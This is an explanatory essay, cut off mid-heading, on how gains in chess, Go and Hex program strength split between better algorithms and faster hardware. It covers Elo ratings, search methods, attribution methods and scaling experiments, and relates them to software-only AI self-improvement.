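# Algorithms versus hardware in the history of game-playing programs, and what the split implies for software-only self-improvement

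## How game programs turn computation into playing strength

Computers have played full games of chess since the late 1950s, and programs for the board game Go date from around 1970. In both games the best programs are now far stronger than any human player. Over those decades programmers found better algorithms while engineers built faster machines, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in playing strength came from each. Published estimates of the algorithms' share range from about a tenth to more than three quarters.

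Software-only self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computers stays fixed, and each improvement speeds up work on the next. The history of game-playing programs offers a partial precedent if better algorithms made programs stronger on the computers available at the time, but a much weaker one if those algorithms helped only as computers got faster.

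Games are a good place to compare algorithms with hardware because the task has never changed. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, recommended chess as a first problem for machine reasoning partly because its rules define the legal moves and the goal exactly, and partly because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the computing power they used grew by a factor of about a hundred million. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has used thousands of games on standard hardware to rate programs, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* charts the top rating on the association's list from 1984 to 2018. Many of the old programs still run, so a tester can put one on a modern computer, or slow a modern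 program down to an old computer's speed, and play them against each other.

### The Elo scale

Nearly all of this evidence comes in Elo ratings. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the scale so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts 1, a draw half and a loss 0. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula, which for players with ratings A and B is:

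expected score of the first player = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

If the first player's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562. The expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64, so the stronger player should take about 64 points from 100 games. With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1, the divisor is 1.1, and the expected score is 0.909. The international chess federation's official table (FIDE, 2023) uses a slightly different curve and gives 0.64 and 0.92 for the same leads.

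The 400 in the formula is a convention. American chess officials already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and Elo kept that number, making a 200-point advantage correspond to a score of roughly 75 per cent, according to the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024).

Only differences between ratings are meaningful on this scale. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so a rating of 2,800 on a list of engines (game-playing programs without their user interfaces) need not equal 2,800 on FIDE's list of human players. Because differences can be added together, a rating list can connect a program from 1985 to one from 2015 through the opponents in between, even though a direct match would be too one-sided to measure the difference between them.

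Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the Elo formula on nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900. Engines with a large rating lead scored somewhat better than the formula predicts, whereas among humans the weaker player did better than predicted. A direct match between two unequal engines will therefore tend to show a wider gap than their ratings on a list. Equally rated engines drew between 46 and 84 per cent of their games, and stronger engines drew more often. In the later part of the record, a real improvement may therefore add few rating points because it turns few draws into wins.

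### Inside a chess engine

A conventional engine generates the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each of them, then the replies to those. This produces a tree in which each node is a position, each branch is a move, and each layer is one ply, a move by one side. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts the average number of branches at about 35 per position. No machine can follow the tree to the end of the game. Shannon assumed 30 legal moves per position and games of 40 moves a side, and arrived at 10^120 variations, which would take a computer checking one per microsecond more than 10^90 years.

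A chess engine stops searching at some depth and uses an evaluation function to estimate who stands better. Shannon's illustrative version gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated), and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It then subtracts the opponent's total. A side that is a rook ahead but has two more weak pawns and ten fewer legal moves scores 5 − 1 − 1, or +3.

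The engine then works backwards from these estimates using the minimax rule. At its own turn it takes the highest value, and at the opponent's turn it assumes the opponent will choose the lowest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black's best replies limit White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

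Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the engine has found that the first move guarantees +1, it can drop the second move as soon as it finds one reply that leaves White below +1. It can skip the remaining replies because White already has a better move. If the engine tries the right replies first, it needs to look at only five of the nine positions, three for the first move and one for each of the other two.

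The mathematicians Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved how far this saving can go. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, a full search visits W^D final positions. With perfect ordering, Marsland's review gives the minimum for alpha-beta as W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For 35 moves per position the formula gives these figures:

| Depth in plies | Final positions in a full search | Minimum with alpha-beta |
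|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

Each extra ply multiplies the work by 35 in a full search and by about six, the square root of 35, with ideal pruning. A computer a hundred times faster could therefore search about 1.3 plies deeper without pruning and about 2.6 plies deeper with it. The better algorithm doubles the depth gained from the faster machine, which is one reason it is hard to divide the credit between them. In both cases the work grows exponentially with depth, so each further ply takes several times as much work as all the earlier ones combined.

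Extra depth helps because an engine doesn't examine moves past its last ply. Marsland describes the horizon effect, in which an engine gives up pawns one after another to push the loss of a queen beyond its depth limit, and then scores the queen as safe. Part of the remedy is a quiescence search, which follows captures and other forcing moves past the limit until the position settles down. Without this search, the engine might stop just after White captures a queen and count White a queen ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next move.

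All of alpha-beta's savings depend on trying good moves early, and programmers became very good at ordering moves this way. Engines search to one ply, then two, then three, and use the best moves from each round to order the next. This also lets them stop whenever time runs out, so the same program can run at almost any speed. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) cites chess programs whose searches were only 1.2 to 2.2 times the theoretical minimum. It also argues that the usual minimum is set too high, since an engine could save more by choosing whichever refutation takes the least search to prove. Measured against the usual minimum, perfect ordering would have saved those programs about half their work at most.

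Bigger savings had to come from changing the tree itself. One way is to reuse results when different orders of moves lead to the same position. Engines store these results in a transposition table, which Plaat and colleagues found cuts the minimal chess tree to about a quarter of its size at a depth of nine plies. The other way is to skip moves that look bad, without proof that they are. Marsland warned in 1986 that such methods were generally unreliable and best avoided, but thirty years later the strongest engines relied on them heavily. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the methods in Stockfish, an open-source engine that won the main computer championship in 2016. Stockfish stops searching a line if a side could pass its turn and still have a good enough position. It also searches unpromising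 moves less deeply and promising ones more deeply.

That version of Stockfish still evaluated positions with a weighted sum like Shannon's, but with many more terms and with weights tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. Later versions use NNUE, a small neural network that runs fast on ordinary processors. A richer evaluation takes longer to compute, which leaves less time to search other positions.

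### Go, random games and neural networks

This approach was harder to apply to Go. Thompson and colleagues count 400 possible chess positions after one move by each side, and more than 130,000 in Go. Go positions are also harder to evaluate because all the stones are alike and the value of each depends on the stones around it, so no measure is as simple as counting queens and rooks in chess.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom described and named in 2006, avoids both difficulties. The program starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree it has built so far, preferring those that have scored well but sometimes choosing ones it has hardly tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position and plays the game out with random or nearly random moves. It then records the result at every position along the path and starts again. After thousands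 of rounds, the good moves have collected most of the visits, and the program plays the most visited one. The tree grows deepest where play looks promising, and no one has to write an evaluation function. Thompson and colleagues credit the method with bringing a program to the level of an advanced amateur on a small nine-by-nine board.

DeepMind's AlphaGo then combined neural networks with tree search. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 a year later. AlphaZero, the more general successor that Silver and colleagues describe, has a single network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The probabilities steer the search towards plausible moves, and the estimate replaces the random games. The search averages these estimates over all the positions below a move.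 Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors partly cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest error up the tree.

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, with one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million per move, while Stockfish examined 70 million a second, or 4.2 billion per move.

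Nodes per move is the most common measure of the computation behind a move. It works well for comparing one program at different speeds, but it can mislead badly when comparing programs of different design. In the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, each AlphaZero node required running a large neural network, while each Stockfish node required only a short sum, so the two node counts were in different units.

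### Which changes count as hardware

A change is algorithmic if it makes a program play better on the same machine with the same time per move. This includes changes to pruning rules, move ordering, evaluation terms, data structures such as the transposition table, and a neural network's learned weights. Hardware means processor speed, the number of cores, the amount of memory, and the money that buys more of each. Giving a program more time per move has much the same effect as giving it a faster processor, since both let it search more nodes per move, and testers often substitute one for the other.

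The largest game-playing machines gained computing power faster than chips improved because their builders also spent more money on chips. Thompson and colleagues make a rough comparison between AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 480 specialised chess processors. They estimate that AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better, for some 7,500 times the computing power.

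Some changes depend on both software and hardware. Marsland's test program had a transposition table with room for only eight thousand entries, and it was overflowing by a search depth of six plies. The table is a software technique, but its benefit at greater depths depends on how much memory the machine has.

### Playing compute and development compute

Everything so far concerns playing compute, the computation a program uses to choose moves during a game. Development compute is the computation used to build the program: training networks, tuning weights, and playing test games to see whether a change helps. Shannon's evaluation function needed almost no development compute because he guessed the smaller weights.

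AlphaZero trained for nine hours to play chess. During that time, 5,000 of Google's specialised neural-network chips, called TPUs, generated 44 million practice games, and another 64 trained the network on them. Generating the games took about 45,000 chip-hours. In the match, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and used a fifteenth of a chip-hour to choose one move. If the chips were equally fast, generating the practice games took as much computation as choosing about 675,000 match moves.

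Training produces a file of learned weights, and anyone who has the file can run the program without repeating the training. A test that equalises only the compute used during play will therefore count the strength gained from training as a software improvement, even though the training took thousands of processors.

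## What it means to split progress between algorithms and hardware

Suppose a tester has an old and a new chess program, and an old and a new computer. S(program, hardware) is the Elo rating a program reaches on a given machine with a fixed time per move. Competition records mostly cover the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new machine, and total progress is the difference between their ratings, S(new, new) − S(old, old). To divide that progress between software and hardware, the tester also has to run at least one mixed pair, such as the old program on the new machine.

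Here are some invented ratings, for a new machine 100 times faster than the old one:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| New program | 2,300 | 3,000 |

The total gain is 1,000 points. If the tester changes the hardware first, the faster machine adds 400 points to the old program, and the new program then adds 600:

hardware = S(old, new) − S(old, old) = 400

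software = S(new, new) − S(old, new) = 600

If the tester changes the program first, the new program adds 300 points on the old machine, and the faster machine then adds 700:

software = S(new, old) − S(old, old) = 300

hardware = S(new, new) − S(new, old) = 700

Software therefore accounts for either 60 or 30 per cent of the gain, even though all four ratings are exact and both calculations are correct. The 300-point difference is the interaction between the two causes, the part of the gain that appears only when the new program runs on the new machine. If the new program had reached only 2,700 on the new machine, there would be no interaction, and software would account for 300 points and hardware for 400 in either order.

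Real interactions can be larger than this. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) provides the numbers for such a table using SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The study ran each solver on 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem, on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. zChaff, a solver from 2001, solved 48 problems on the old computer and 71 on the new one. MapleSat, from 2019, solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. Upgrading both the solver and the computer adds 147 solved problems. Software accounts for 84 per cent of that gain if the computer is upgraded first, but 20 per cent if the solver is upgraded first.

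Fichte and colleagues found that new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. This comparison shows which upgrade helps more on its own. But for zChaff and MapleSat, the gains from the two separate upgrades add up to only 52 problems, and the other 95 problems gained needed both upgrades.

A common way to get a single answer is to average each factor's contribution over the possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. In the invented table, software would get 450 points and hardware 550. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this method to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms, computing power and training data, three factors that can be changed in six orders. They credited algorithms with between 25 and 70 per cent of the improvement, depending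 on which two systems they compared.

Weitze (2025) argues in *Causal Attribution Bounds* that the average is only one of many defensible answers. Each cause should get full credit for what it achieves alone, but any division of the joint effect is reasonable, so Weitze recommends reporting the whole range. For the invented table, software's share would range from 30 to 60 per cent.

The range widens if one cause helped bring about the other. Programmers write for the machines they have and use them to tune and test their programs. If nobody would have written the new program without the new computers, hardware could also get credit for the 300 points that the program adds on the old machine. Under Weitze's rules, software's share could then be anything from zero to 60 per cent.

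### Compute-equivalent gain

Instead of fixing the machine and measuring the extra strength, a tester can fix the strength and measure the computation saved. The compute-equivalent gain at strength s is

G(s) = computation the old program needs to reach s / computation the new program needs to reach s

Researchers use the same idea for training neural networks. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a network to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation seven years later. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) defines the software efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish by how much the computation needed for a given performance has fallen.

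Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare improvements measured on different tests in a common unit. They start with a system trained with computation C, add an improvement, and measure the new performance. They then estimate the training computation C′ that the unimproved system would have needed to perform as well, and the gain is C′/C.

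Hernandez and Brown ask how much less computation a new method needs to match an older method's result, while Davidson and colleagues ask how much more computation the older method would need to match the new one's. Anson Ho notes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that people often treat these as the same number, though they can differ.

They are the same if the two programs' strength curves are parallel. Plot strength against the logarithm of computation, and suppose that both programs follow straight lines that rise by b points for each tenfold increase. If the new program's line is d points higher, the old program needs d/b tenfold increases to catch up. The compute-equivalent gain is then

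G = 10^(d/b)

and the chosen strength has dropped out. With a lead of 300 points and a slope of 200 points per tenfold increase, the gain is 10^1.5, or about 32, at every strength. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, a single test at any scale is then enough to find the constant.

The lines in the invented table aren't parallel. A machine 100 times faster adds 400 points to the old program, or 200 per tenfold increase, but 700 points to the new one, or 350 per tenfold increase. If both lines stay straight beyond the measured points, then

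log₁₀ G(s) = (s − 2,000)/200 − (s − 2,300)/350

With the old machine's computation per move as the unit, this gives:

| Strength | Old program needs | New program needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 2,300 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 2,400 | 100 | 1.9 | 52 |
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

So the new program is 7 times or 1,000 times as efficient as the old one, depending on the playing strength used for the comparison. The largest figure is the least certain, because it depends on how the old program would play with a thousand times the computation of the new machine. If the old program stops improving before it reaches a strength of 3,000, no amount of computation is enough and the gain at that strength is undefined.

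Something similar happens with language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less training computation to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

When an algorithm's gain grows with scale, it can look as though researchers are steadily finding new ideas. In the invented example, the new program's gain over the old one would rise from 32 on the old machine to 1,000 on the new one, without any change to the code. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of Transformers that share one design but use more training computation each year. The Transformers' efficiency gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs,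 but stays at a factor of two when measured against a simpler kind of Transformer.

### Software adapted to bigger computers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this problem to chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), a post that offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. Christiano divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third part exists because programmers design newer engines to play at a much higher level, on machines that can search much further. One commenter gave the example that modern engines use very large transposition tables, while older ones had to manage with little memory.

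Christiano proposed two matches to separate better software from adaptation to hardware. In the first, the old engine runs on a typical machine of its time, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. This measures the improvement in software at the old engine's intended level of play. In the second, the new engine runs on a typical machine of its own time, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to catch up. This measures better software and adaptation to hardware together.

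In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine wins with 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Better software then accounts for a factor of 100, and adaptation for the remaining factor of 100. In the invented table above, better software accounts for a factor of 7 and adaptation for about 140, which multiply to give the gain of 1,000 at the new program's strength. The bigger computer is a separate factor of 100. A comparison at an intermediate strength, such as 2,400, counts part of the adaptation as better software.

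The match at the old engine's level shows how much modern software would have helped people who had only the old computers. Christiano wanted this figure in order to predict what very large investments in software research might achieve. The match at the new engine's level shows how much extra hardware would have been needed to reach today's strength if software research had stopped.

The comparison at the old level may understate what researchers could have achieved had they kept working on very slow computers, because few people still try to make engines strong on them. Christiano partly corrected for this by using whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny computer, even if it isn't the current champion. S(new, old) then stands for the best modern software for the old machine, so the program in that cell of the table may differ from the one in S(new, new).

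Christiano also wanted to limit the new engine to the old machine's memory, and to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them took more computation than people could have used at the time. Otherwise, gains from development compute would be counted as the work of human researchers. Another reply went further and argued that the strongest engines get most of their advantage from neural networks, which only became practical on new hardware, while the search methods around them are fairly old.

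### Elo points, compute ratios and shares of variance

Elo points and compute ratios can rank software and hardware in opposite orders, even when both come from the same four ratings. In the invented table, the new program needs one-seventh as much computation as the old one to reach 2,000, the old program's rating on the old machine. The new machine supplies 100 times more computation, so hardware looks far more important by this measure. But if the tester changes the hardware first and counts Elo points, software gets 600 and hardware 400, because the software gain is then measured on the new machine, where the new program's lead is largest.

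The two measures also combine differently, since compute savings multiply and Elo points add, so a fair comparison needs the logarithms of the savings. Suppose the lines are parallel, and software saves a factor of 32 while hardware supplies a factor of 100. The base-10 logarithms are about 1.5 and 2, and the Elo gains are 300 and 400 points. Hardware is ahead on both measures, but the raw factors make software's contribution look like less than a third of hardware's, when it is three-quarters.

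Straight lines are a simplification, because each further increase in speed usually adds fewer Elo points than the one before. Suppose a program gains 300 points from its first tenfold increase in computation and 200 from its second. Programmers make it ten times as efficient at every strength, and engineers make the computer ten times as fast. Software and hardware have contributed equally by any compute measure, and together they add 500 points. But the tester would credit 300 points to whichever is changed first and 200 to the other. The split of Elo points can therefore depend on the order of the changes, even when the compute-equivalent gain is constant and there is no adaptation to hardware.

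Regression studies report a third quantity, the share of the variation in ratings that computing power explains. Thompson and colleagues put it at 88 per cent for chess programs. This differs from the share of progress that hardware caused, because software and computers improved over the same years. Imagine three programs from different dates, each run on a machine of its time, with ratings of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 and relative speeds of 1, 10 and 100. A straight line of 500 points per tenfold increase in speed fits them perfectly, so computing power explains 100 per cent of the variation. But if the oldest and newest are the two programs in the invented table, a tenfold increase in speed is worth only 200 points to the old program and 350 to the new one. The regression's 500 points therefore also include all the gains from better software over those years.

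The share of variance that computing power explains also depends on which programs are in the sample. If every program ran on the same computer with the same time per move, computing power would explain none of the variation in strength, even if each program would play much better on a faster machine.

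## One program tested at many speeds

To turn an Elo lead into a compute-equivalent gain, a tester has to know how much strength extra computation adds. The simplest way to measure this is to play a program against a copy of itself that has more time or searches deeper. Both run the same code, so apart from luck, the score depends only on the difference in computation.

Ken Thompson tested the chess program Belle at different search depths in the 1970s. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) takes his results from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. Each extra ply of search added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Each ply added less above 2,000, where Belle was searching about seven plies or more. Newborn repeated the test at greater depths and found a similar decline in the gain per ply.

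Levy and Newborn also estimated that an engine has to run six times as fast to search one ply deeper, which agrees with the factor for ideal alpha-beta pruning. A sixfold speedup is about 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling of speed. This figure is rough because Thompson's matches lasted only 20 games, and a rating difference estimated from so few games can easily be off by 80 points.

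Levy and Newborn supported the figure of 200 points per ply with the best programs of 1978 to 1989, whose ratings rose by about that much for every ply that faster hardware added. Grace finds this implausible, since it would mean that better software contributed roughly nothing in eleven years. Most of those programs were also rated above 2,000, where Belle's gains per ply had already begun to shrink.

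### Doubling the nodes

Later testers counted nodes per move instead of plies. Michael Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) tested Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, at thirteen speeds. The fastest was 17.5 million nodes per move, chosen to match the conditions under which the CCRL, a volunteer rating list, had rated the engine at 3,302. Hippke played the engine at this speed against itself with half the time, then at half speed against quarter speed, and so on for twelve halvings. He subtracted the rating points lost at each halving from 3,302 and got a rating of 1,903 at 4,300 nodes per move.

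Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, ran a similar series with Houdini 3, from another family of top engines, but fixed the number of nodes directly instead of the time. It covers thirteen doublings, from 2,000 nodes per move to 16.4 million. Here are some of the steps that the two series share:

| Thousands of nodes per move | Elo gained by Stockfish 8 | Elo gained by Houdini 3 |
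|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 335 | 280 |
| 16 to 32 | 277 | 208 |
| 64 to 128 | 175 | 156 |
| 256 to 512 | 67 | 134 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 35 | 93 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 14 | 68 |

The Stockfish series is noisier than these rows suggest. Two of the omitted steps, from 34,000 to 68,000 nodes and from 137,000 to 273,000, gained 86 and 53 points, well below their neighbours. The 14-point gain at the top comes from only 100 games and has a standard error of around 20, so the true gain could be zero or 50.

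Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the slower half of the series, which should have cut the error to about 15 points. But the last three steps still jump from 277 to 201 to 335, which is too much for chance alone. Hippke's computer searched about 7.8 million nodes a second, so 4,300 nodes took roughly half a millisecond, and small delays in the clock or the match software could have affected the results. The general pattern still holds, with the four fastest doublings adding 97 points in total and the four slowest adding 899.

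The Houdini series is much smoother. Laskos played 5,000 games at each of the six slowest steps and about 1,000 at each of the four fastest. The last step took three days. The gain fell at every step, from 303 points for the first doubling to 68 for the thirteenth. In all, 8,192 times as much computation added 2,066 points.

Houdini gained far more than Stockfish from each doubling of nodes above a million per move. One reader asked Hippke whether Stockfish was better suited to slow computers, and Hippke thought it wasn't. Developers test most changes in very fast games, at a few million nodes per move, and tune for competitions with longer time limits, so probably nobody works on performance at lower node counts.

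A third engine, Komodo 9.3, shows the same decline. In *Doubling of time control*, the tester fastgm doubled Komodo's thinking time eight times, starting from games of about ten seconds a side, and ran 3,000 games at each step. The first doubling added 144 points and the last added 51.

Extending such curves until they level off gives only an uncertain estimate of the rating of perfect play. Laskos added up the gains that the fitted curve predicted for all future doublings and got about 4,810 on the CCRL scale. Don Dailey, one of Komodo's programmers, got 4,210 from different data, according to a discussion in *Elo Increase per Doubling*. The two estimates differ by 600 points, and Dailey's reasons for doubt included the possibility that the fitted formula was the wrong one.

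### Stockfish's own tests

Stockfish's developers need to know how much a small speed-up helps, because many proposed changes make the program slightly faster or slower. Their wiki page *Useful data* puts the gain from a 1 per cent speed-up at 2.1 Elo points in games of 10 seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and at 1.4 points in games six times as long. If those rates held up to a doubling of speed, the doubling would add about 146 points in the shorter games and 99 in the longer ones.

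They don't hold that far. In the longer games, a copy with eight times as much time scored 218 points higher over 1,000 games, an average of 73 per doubling. A copy with eight processor threads and no extra time gained only 179 points, because threads searching the same tree duplicate some of each other's work.

Playing strength also depends on memory. Cutting the transposition table from 256 megabytes to one lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 95 points in games of four minutes a side. In games a quarter as long, the drop was 48 points when the table was cut from 64 megabytes to one. A faster processor with the same small table would therefore add less strength than a curve based on nodes per move predicts. Limited memory could also affect reruns of modern engines at old speeds, and Hippke warns that memory was limited in the Stockfish 8 experiment.

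### Do draws cause the flattening?

The flattening could come from the high draw rates that Berg found among strong engines. If two copies draw 90 per cent of their games, the faster one scores only 55 per cent even if it wins all the rest, a lead of 35 Elo points. So the Elo gain per doubling could shrink even if doubling the speed improves play as much as before.

In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the programmer H. G. Muller compares two hypothetical engines. One wins 9.9 per cent of its games, loses 0.1 per cent and draws the rest. The other wins 10.9 per cent, loses 1.1 per cent and draws the rest. Both lead their opponents by about 35 Elo points, but the second engine loses about ten times as often. Muller called the Elo figure very misleading in such cases. Sven Schüle replied that two players who nearly always draw are about equal, and that a ratio between two tiny numbers is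 artificial.

One way to check is to throw out the draws and compute the rating difference from wins and losses alone, as 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses). Laskos published the full results for Houdini, which give these figures:

| Thousands of nodes per move | Share of draws | Elo gain with draws | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| 32 to 64 | 33% | 179 | 305 |
| 128 to 256 | 43% | 136 | 268 |
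| 1,024 to 2,048 | 57% | 93 | 247 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 67% | 68 | 234 |

From 128,000 nodes upwards, the ordinary gain falls by half. The gain without draws falls by only 34 points, with a standard error of about 27, so it may not be declining. At lower speeds, the gain without draws drops from 416 to 268, which is far too much to be noise. So for Houdini, draws account for most of the flattening at high speed, but each doubling really was worth more at very low speed.

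In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair ran the same comparison with a weaker engine, Gaviota. As the search grew from 2,000 to 128,000 nodes per move, the gain from a doubling fell from 194 to 124 Elo points counting draws, but only from 265 to 245 excluding them.

In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, a discussion begun by Blass (2021), Larry Kaufman, who also worked on Komodo, recommends basing ratings only on wins and losses. He says that on this scale the gains don't shrink as engines get more time, and may even grow.

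The choice of scale can also change which engine appears to benefit more from extra time. In Ed Schröder's *time odds matches* (2021), eleven engines each played with two seconds per move against a copy of themselves with one second. Doubling the time gained Stockfish 14 38 Elo points and Fruit 2.1, an engine about 1,000 points weaker, 121. But the Stockfish with more time won about 5.2 games for every loss, compared with only 3.6 for Fruit. Stockfish's ratio is imprecise because it lost under 3 per cent of its games, but the ratios show no sign of Fruit's threefold advantage in Elo.

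Testers can also reduce draws by starting from positions where one side is close to winning and letting each engine play both sides. In a match reported in *Useful data*, a newer version of Stockfish led an older one by 164 points from such positions, but by 72 from balanced ones.

### Playouts in Go

Go offers a separate check because the usual scoring adds half a point to one side, which rules out draws. A tester can easily vary the computation in programs that use Monte Carlo tree search by setting the number of random games, or playouts, per move.

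Grace reproduces curves for three such programs. Pachi's developers, Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly, measured its strength against another Go program as they raised the number of playouts per move. Each doubling added fewer Elo points than the last. Spreading the search over a cluster of computers without fast shared memory worked less well than running the same number of playouts on one machine.

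The other two curves come from a 2008 project with MoGo, then one of the best programs, and the much weaker FatMan. The testers started FatMan at 1,024 playouts per move and MoGo at 64, which made them about equally strong, then repeatedly doubled both numbers. Each doubling added roughly 100 points, though the gains gradually shrank. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy with half its computation about 65 per cent of the time. Rémi Coulom notes in *Go questions* that the study used the small nine-by-nine board, and guesses that returns diminish even faster against human opponents.

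So returns can diminish without any draws. One possible cause is systematic error in the playouts. If the random moves usually lead to the wrong side winning a fight between two groups of stones, another thousand playouts will mostly repeat the error until the search tree grows deep enough to resolve the fight. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller (2013) collected positions known to be difficult for many programs of this kind and tested how the programs performed as the number of simulations rose.

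The best settings for a program also change with the amount of computation. Baudiš and Gailly report in *PACHI* (2012) that the relative value of Pachi's search rules depended on the time available, so they tested at several levels of computation, including about 5,000 playouts per move against one opponent and 20,000 against another.

Evidence on programs with neural networks is thinner. *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines* describes a Go program that gained 168 points when its time was doubled on a phone and 147 on a PC more than ten times as fast. Each match had only 80 games, so the difference means little, but the gain at high speed was still large. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, whose design follows AlphaZero's, appeared to reach a limit. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported gains of just 1 to 7 points per doubling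 above 400,000 nodes per move, although draws would also have reduced those figures.

### Training and playing compute in Hex

All of these tests vary playing compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied development compute too. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex can't end in a draw, and its board can be any size.

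Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks of different sizes, on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots on each board then played 1,024 games against each other. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each snapshot was.

On every board, the best strength for a given amount of training compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, then levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, ten times as much compute added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

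Jones sums up the slope by saying that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, and compares it to a simple model suggested by Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds the highest number two-thirds of the time. In general, the chance of winning is

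C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

which is the Elo formula for players with ratings of 400 × log₁₀ C. The model therefore predicts 400 points for each tenfold increase, or 120 per doubling, somewhat less than the 500 that Jones measured. Jones treats the resemblance as possibly a coincidence.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar straight lines for AlphaZero programs that play Connect Four and Pentago, as long as compute was the limiting factor. The best network size also grew predictably with compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that developers can therefore choose a network size in advance to suit their training budget.

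Jones also let trained networks search between 1 and 512 nodes per move on the nine-by-nine board. More search made each network stronger, but the gains eventually tapered off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later showed that, for one of these networks, a curve fitted to its results with smaller searches could predict its strength with larger ones.

Together, the two sets of results show that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much playing compute, until the search was down to a single node. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less playing compute than training compute, because playing compute is used only on the positions that come up, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might.

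At that rate, if a test equalises only the compute used during play, training an existing design ten times as long would look like a 15-fold gain in software efficiency.

### From Elo to compute

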